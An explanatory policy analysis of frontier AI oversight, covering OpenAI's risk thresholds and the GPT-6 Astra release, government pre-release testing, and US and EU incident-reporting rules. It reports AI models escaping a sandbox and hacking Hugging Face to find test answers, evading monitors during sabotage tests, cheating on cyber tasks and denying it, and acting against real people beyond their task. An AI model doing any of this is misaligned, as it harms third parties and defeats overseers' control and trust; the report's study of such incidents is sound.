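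Astra also exposed a gap in OpenAI's tiers for Europe. The EU Code requires the tiers for each named risk to include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published cyber scale ends at Tier 3, which has almost the same wording as Critical, so once Astra reached Critical, the scale had no higher tier. OpenAI would need to define a Tier 4, unless the full version it gives the AI Office already has one. The rule is useful because without it a company could reach the top of its own scale and have no further point at which it must reconsider.

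### Whether a restricted release keeps the promise

The restriction on who could use Astra was meant to be brief. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it within days. The limits on what people could do with it lasted longer. Only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with access for more defenders to follow. Everyone else got a model trained to refuse such requests, plus monitoring that could stop a suspicious task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed".

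There is a good argument that this kept the Seoul promise. A threshold under the commitments is the point at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so companies are expected to take safeguards into account. The promise not to deploy applies only when safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, so a capability alone doesn't forbid release. The EU Code's examples of safety measures likewise include limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually.

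OpenAI also had evidence that its safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Neither model had its full production safeguards during the tests.

On a stricter reading, OpenAI deployed a model above its threshold. The threshold it had published was a capability, and Astra still had that capability when the public got access. The safeguards had to keep people from using it, and they had known weaknesses. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the model's own refusals with this probability:

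1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

The real chance of harm would be lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, and one answer is rarely enough for a major attack. But OpenAI also found weaknesses in monitoring. Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage, and its written reasoning revealed less than Sol's did.

The deeper problem is that OpenAI has not published a figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance for safeguards.

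OpenAI's original framework was more definite. It rated the risk that remained after safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and rates capabilities rather than remaining risk. The change made the ratings easier to test but removed the closest thing OpenAI had to a published limit on remaining risk.

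The more permissive reading fits the Seoul text better, because the commitments treat safeguards as a reason to go ahead. On that reading, OpenAI kept its promise if it assessed the remaining risk correctly. But the commitments also call for thresholds that let someone assess whether a model has breached them. An outsider could check Astra's capabilities against the Critical definition, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the "sufficiently" condition, which decided the release.

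### Later changes and a proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI has since added more points at which it can stop a model from advancing. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This process deserves more trust than one that never stops a release, although OpenAI still sets the standard.

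OpenAI now argues that developers should share thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. Common limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being more careful. OpenAI left open who would enforce them and what role governments would have.

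The proposed measure also has problems. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

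OpenAI suggested basing the criteria for the first shared threshold on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI released Astra while reporting that it was harder to monitor than the model before it, so whether Astra met such criteria would have depended on how large a decline they allowed.

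## Testing models with government evaluators

A developer that sets its own thresholds usually also runs the tests used to determine whether a model has crossed them. A government evaluator can check the developer's testing by running its own tests, often with the developer's safeguards switched off, and reaching its own conclusions about what the model can do.

The public frameworks mostly let companies decide whether government evaluators test their models. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories consider their home government's test results only "as appropriate", and none of the three state laws requires developers to give the government a model to test. Evaluators therefore get most of their access through agreements with developers.

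### Four evaluators and their powers

The UK's AISI describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department. No statute gives it power over developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and draft legislation to grant it that standing had not passed. The NSA's role comes from the June 2026 order. Only the EU's AI Office works under a statute that binds developers.

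| Evaluator | Legal basis | Access and timing | What it tests | Who sees the result | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No statute; agreements with companies | Before release if the company agrees; downloadable models at any time after release | Cyberattack, persuasion and other risks from advanced models | The company and the UK government; AISI publishes some findings | No |
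| US CAISI | No statute of its own; agreements with five developers | Before release, including versions with reduced safeguards | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | The company and US officials; some tests take place in classified settings | No |
| NSA | June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, if the developer takes part | Cyber capabilities only | US officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Not under the order |
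| EU AI Office | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | On request, when the Commission opens an evaluation | Compliance with the act, and systemic risks | The Commission and the developer, under confidentiality rules | No approval needed before release, but the Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The AI Office's powers come from Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act. The Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its API or to its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers suit an investigation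 better than a routine check before launch, because the Commission needs a reason to start an evaluation.

AISI, by contrast, cannot compel a company to do anything, yet it has published detailed results on models from several developers. Strong legal powers are of little use without people who know how to test a model, but because AISI lacks such powers, its testing depends on developers' continued cooperation.

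### From the Bletchley promise to signed agreements

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify which models companies would provide, or how early. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had not given AISI the access that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had announced. Google DeepMind had allowed some early testing, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet provided an unreleased model. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected that companies could not meet separate demands in every country.

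Practice changed within months. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that is now CAISI. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

In spring 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access as well, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Reduced safeguards matter because when a model refuses a dangerous request,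 evaluators learn little about whether it could have complied. Meta is not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware describes them as every major American frontier laboratory.

The legal position has barely changed since Bletchley. A company that provided no access in early 2024 broke a political promise. Withdrawing from CAISI's testing today would mainly put a company's relations with the government at risk.

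### The American procedure, step by step

The June 2026 order set up a separate route through the NSA. The order's text on the White House website gives only an outline, and the detailed framework is secret. Suppose Larkfield's engineers notice that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the company wants to give it to 40 banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027.

Larkfield begins by asking the government whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model. Asking is optional, and Larkfield can do it while the model is still under development. Asking does not commit Larkfield to the later steps, because the order lists the request and the access as separate things a developer "would be able to" do.

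Officials then measure the model against the classified benchmark. They presumably need to run it, or watch Larkfield run it, so they need some access before they designate it. The order's 30-day limit and its protections for confidentiality and intellectual property apply only after designation. The secret framework may cover the earlier stage too. If it doesn't, Larkfield would have to negotiate those terms itself.

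The director of the NSA decides whether the model crosses the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order provides no way to appeal the decision. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that the decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more than any civilian agency about how states attack computer networks, but outsiders can't check its work as easily.

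If the model qualifies, Larkfield may give the government access for up to 30 days. The period ends when Larkfield releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For a partner release on 1 March, 30 days of access would begin on 30 January. If the benchmark and the designation took three weeks, Larkfield would have to submit the model by 9 January. If the public release followed on 1 April, the government would have first received the model 82 days before the public did.

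Finally, Larkfield and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had already done this on its own with Claude Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious flaws. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, Anthropic expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Larkfield's 40 banks and hospitals would seem to fit the stated purpose of protecting critical infrastructure, but the company could not tell from the order whether officials might object to one of them or propose a competitor's customer instead.

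The order never lets the government refuse a release. If the NSA found on day 29 that the model was far more dangerous than expected, it could warn Larkfield and ask it to wait.

### What has happened since August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through the framework with the industry the next day. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, called the document that companies saw at that meeting a "current draft", so some terms may still have been open. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta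 and Nvidia took part in the discussions, but that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies not invited to the August meeting remained "in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had access to it.

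Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train against and hides which weaknesses the NSA worries about. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. Officials could publish how long a designation takes, how they protect a company's weights and how they choose partners without helping attackers, and this would let a start-up prepare as well as Google can.

Neither the government nor any developer has publicly identified a model that went through the full procedure. Designations may be secret, so the procedure could have been used regularly or not at all. The closest public example came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies stated that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed the discoveries with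 the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The order was meant to produce this kind of cooperation, but the article does not connect this case to the framework.

### Thirty days and the ban on licensing

An earlier draft of the order, from May 2026, would have given the government up to 90 days, but Trump rejected it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The law firm's account on Mondaq describes the final figure as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. An even earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

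A 90-day review is long for a developer because a competitor might release a better model before it ends. Evaluators can run existing tests in 30 days but probably can't build new ones. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 therefore makes the quality of the benchmark much more important, since officials will have little time to improvise if a model does something unexpected.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause applies only to that section and does not remove any power the government already has. Another clause prevents a company from relying on the order in court against the government.

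Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it had done so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, before the framework was ready, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

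The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The center is a political opponent of the administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the one on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent. But critics on the other side of politics share part of the concern. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the choice of trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was fighting the designation in court.

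The order lets a developer release a model without asking anyone, so "licensing" is too strong a word for it. The word better describes what happened to OpenAI in June, when it waited for permission that no published rule required. This informal version may be worse for a developer than a real licence, because a licensing law would normally contain criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. OpenAI had only a request from a government that had just taken a rival's models off the market. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and its main demand is that Congress specify in law when and how a president may restrict a model. A House bill from November 2026 would require a 30-day NSA review, with a possible 30-day extension.

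### What AISI's cyber tests have found

Of the four evaluators, AISI has published the fullest results, mostly on cyberattacks. In its simpler tests, a model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt.

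A long chain of steps makes the final score very sensitive to small changes in reliability. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts then has this chance of completing each step:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

To finish 60%, it needs only slightly more:

0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

A model that appears to fail most of the time may therefore be close to succeeding most of the time. But the steps in the real simulation were not equally hard. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, rather than the 12 or so expected if every step were equally hard, so the harder steps probably came near the end.

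AISI soon saw such a rise when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5, since chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the newer Mythos also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A developer that submits an early version for testing and keeps training it may release a noticeably more capable model than the one the evaluator tested.

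The next simulation was much harder. "Zero Energy" imitates the network of a company with valuable research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Even 11 successes in 11 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 70% under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper, at a median of $168 per success compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

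AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models did once inside the network, since they carried out original security research that AISI had not seen from earlier models. It is harder to accept for an entire attack, because a setup error gave both models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login details. The simulation also had no human defenders, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the tests don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

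The test also provides outside evidence on OpenAI's decision to class Astra as Critical. AISI used a network that OpenAI had not designed and found a large gap between Astra and the previous model, which is consistent with that decision. The test does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release, because AISI ran it without them.

### Where the tests fall short

The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Five months is about five times the American access window, so evaluators have to guess what the next models will be able to do and start building tests long before those models arrive. When every run succeeds, the test no longer measures the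 limit of a model's ability. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, which will at least show whether they can solve it too.

Government evaluators need a developer's consent to test a closed model, and companies largely decide when access begins and which version they hand over. A developer that expects an embarrassing result could offer access only a few days before launch and still call it pre-release testing. AISI can test models that anyone can download without asking the developer. It found that two leading Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An evaluator that finds a dangerous skill in a closed American model can't stop its release, but an early warning is useful because defenders may have only a few months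 before a similar skill is free to download.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as the *International AI Safety Report* described. This makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A model that completes a simulated attack almost certainly has much of the skill involved, whatever it believed about the situation, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have held back. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two, so an evaluator should be more cautious about reassuring the public than about warning it.

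A high score can also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit it when asked. A model that gets the answer by a forbidden shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, so evaluators have to read through what the model did before they trust its score. That takes skilled people and time, and the access window is short.

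The tests can also be dangerous. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and moved several teams onto security work. Its changes included tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation could resume. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the pause. AISI may already have learned something about the model, but it could not run its riskiest cyber tests in the last days before the launch, and OpenAI had no duty to wait. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

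Governments also compete with the companies for a small group of experts, and politics can make hiring harder. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to press reports, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. It is reasonable to want evaluators to have some distance from the industry, but a rule against hiring anyone who had worked at a leading laboratory would exclude many of the people who best understand the models.

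Private evaluators, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place inside their companies, could relieve some of the pressure. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who introduced the November bill, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that these evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about tests that rely on classified knowledge of attackers or weapons. His argument is weaker for tests like AISI's, because they use simulated networks and AISI publishes the results.

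### Joint tests between countries

If every government tested every model separately, companies would face the burden that Clegg objected to in 2024, and small countries could not afford to take part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024, is partly a response to these problems. Its members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

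In the first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and performance in several languages. The second exercise compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. In the third, in 2025, members tested AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

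The exercises mainly tested the institutes' evaluation methods. Two institutes can give the same model the same task and get different scores because they worded the instructions differently, allowed a different number of attempts or used a different grader. Until they remove those differences, a Japanese result can't replace a British one. The network adds most by testing in many languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that the developer hardly tested, and no single institute has native speakers of every language. The first two exercises used models that were already available to download, so the institutes didn't need any company's permission but also couldn't warn anyone before release.

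The American framework may make joint testing of unreleased models harder, because such testing depends on governments sharing access. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and the UK did not respond. If foreign governments do not qualify, a developer that follows the American procedure might have to keep its model from AISI until the NSA's 30 days are over. If they do qualify, AISI could receive the model with the first group of partners and test it before the public release, but the US government would have a say in whether AISI received it.

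## Reporting releases, internal use and incidents

Officials mostly depend on the developer's own reports to learn how a company uses an unreleased model or what went wrong in an experiment. The three state laws require a report on each new model, regular summaries of the risk from models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents. The EU Code has no separate report on internal use, but its report on each model covers part of that subject.

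### The report on each new model

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the basic version of this report has seven items, which most companies would publish anyway: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

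A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. All of this can go in the system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a full replacement text filed in May, also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

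Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so the report can be due before the public launch. If Larkfield gives its model to 40 banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, it must publish the report by 1 March. Giving the model to CAISI or a hired tester does not count as deployment, because the definition excludes access that is mainly for evaluation.

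The EU Code's equivalent, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office and is far more detailed. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its contents include:

- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would change that;
- all test results relevant to the risk, how the developer scored them and, where possible, how people did on the same tasks;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
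- any available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality;
- how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see the full test results until three weeks after release. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its case for accepting the risk and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The state laws require a new report only for a new or substantially modified model.

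Larkfield could probably meet California's reporting requirements for its biology trial with a short paragraph saying that the model substantially helped graduates plan the work, that Larkfield added safeguards and that outside specialists failed to defeat them. The AI Office would also get both groups' success rates and an account of how Larkfield ran and graded the trial. But the European public might see less than Californians do, because the Code's limits on publishing frameworks also apply to Model Reports.

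Independent scientists could check as well as the AI Office could whether 50 graduates per group were enough, so there is little reason to keep the trial's design confidential.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company's most capable model is often still available only inside the company. California, New York and Illinois therefore require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in California, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

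None of the three laws specifies what the summary must contain or how thorough the underlying assessment must be. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary on the state laws, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to assess less. A developer's own framework limits the problem, because it must cover internal use and the developer must follow it. But if Larkfield's framework provides for one internal assessment a year, Larkfield will have something new to report in only one quarter out of four.

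The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws, which may encourage companies to be candid. The New York State Senate's text lets the office that runs the scheme share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow this only for incident reports and some reports from employees. If Larkfield's summary showed that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs power stations, California's emergency officials would have no express power under SB 53 to forward it to the NSA. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

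Under the EU Code, the Model Report describes how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or monitor other models. But the report is due when the model goes on the market, so a model used only inside the company might never have one.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | AI Office gets the full report; the public gets a summary where necessary |
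| Internal use | Office of Emergency Services; confidential | Office within the Department of Financial Services; confidential | Emergency Management Agency; confidential | Part of the Model Report |
| Incident | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records law | Same office as above; exempt | Same agency and the attorney general; exempt | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; no duty to publish |
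| State's yearly report on incidents, anonymised | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 | Not covered |

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four clauses:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
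3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkfield's weights, the first clause would not require Larkfield to report the theft until it led to an injury. By then the thief might have had the model for months. The EU Code treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself, whether a person or the model did it.

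**Catastrophic harm.** The second clause applies only to harm above the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage. Officials would hear about a disaster of that size even without a reporting law, though they might not know that an AI model had contributed. The EU Code covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations, with no minimum number of victims or financial loss. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

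**Loss of control.** A single injury is enough under the third clause, but the laws don't define loss of control. Under the EU Code, a developer doesn't have to decide whether control was lost, because a death counts if the model directly or indirectly led to it.

Only the fourth clause, which covers deception, can apply before anyone has come to harm, and only if all of its several conditions are met. The EU Code has no separate equivalent. It would treat deception that causes no harm as at most a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a developer to update its Model Report but does not itself require an incident report.

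An early account of the RAISE Act on Mondaq describes a version with a broader definition of an incident, which also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorised access to its weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. A California State Senate press release on SB 53 gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and did not mention injury. The final text of SB 53 requires far fewer reports than that description suggests.

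### When a report is due

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. Illinois also gives 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days for New York, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the shorter deadline as a significant reversal that legislative leaders won in negotiations. The trigger matters as much as the number of days, because a company can suspect an incident long before it is certain.

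All three states require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But three of the four clauses that define a critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. If thieves took Larkfield's weights and announced an attack for the next day, the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule would not apply.

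The EU Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or considers it reasonably likely. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks. It submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

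A state report can be very short. This one would probably be enough in all three states:

> On 9 March 2027, during internal use, a Larkfield model gave false information to the engineers monitoring it and switched off the limits on its internet access. This is a critical safety incident because the model used deception to defeat our controls and showed a materially increased risk of an autonomous cyberattack.

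The state report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and a note that the model was in internal use. For the EU, Larkfield would also have to describe the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, and later provide a root cause analysis. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short state report could leave open, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the event and whether similar events had happened before.

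All three laws also let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as at least equivalent, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might hold the test answers.

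According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, and the company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and said so publicly the next day.

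The first three clauses of the state definition don't fit, because no injuries are known and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents' conduct did resemble two of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53, a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, but the second clause requires actual harm on a catastrophic scale.

Arnold and Llerena think the breach may have met some conditions of the remaining clause, on deception, but doubt that it met all of them. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but that is deception only if they also misled the company. The early public accounts did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

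SB 53 does not exclude the breach merely because it began in a test. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which overstates the exclusion.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little financial harm is far less severe than mass casualties. OpenAI could also argue that its models' hacking skills were already known. But the breach showed that the models would use those skills against an uninvolved company without being instructed to, and OpenAI later called it a "warning shot". The condition is vague enough that a careful company could have decided either way about reporting the breach.

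Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was probably right about the first three clauses. But he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its fuller account of the breach, so he may not have had all the information relevant to the clause on deception.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Deadline, counted from 20 July | Did the breach qualify? |
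|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | Yes | 24 hours: 21 July | No known danger to life |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | 72 hours: 23 July | Doubtful, as in California |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties | Five days: 25 July | Probably |
| SB 53, ordinary report | Yes | 15 days: 4 August | No, according to the state |

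The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, but the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A policy brief from Carahsoft, a technology supplier, gives the same start date for incident reporting. The RAISE Act also applies from that day.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach under the European Code, but this isn't certain because the Code takes the term "serious incident" from the AI Act, whose definition prevails in any conflict. OpenAI could argue that the breach did too little damage to count, or that an unreleased research model falls outside the Act. The second argument is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed to partners in June, was also involved. The Code doesn't require companies to publish incident reports, so the public record would not show whether OpenAI filed one.

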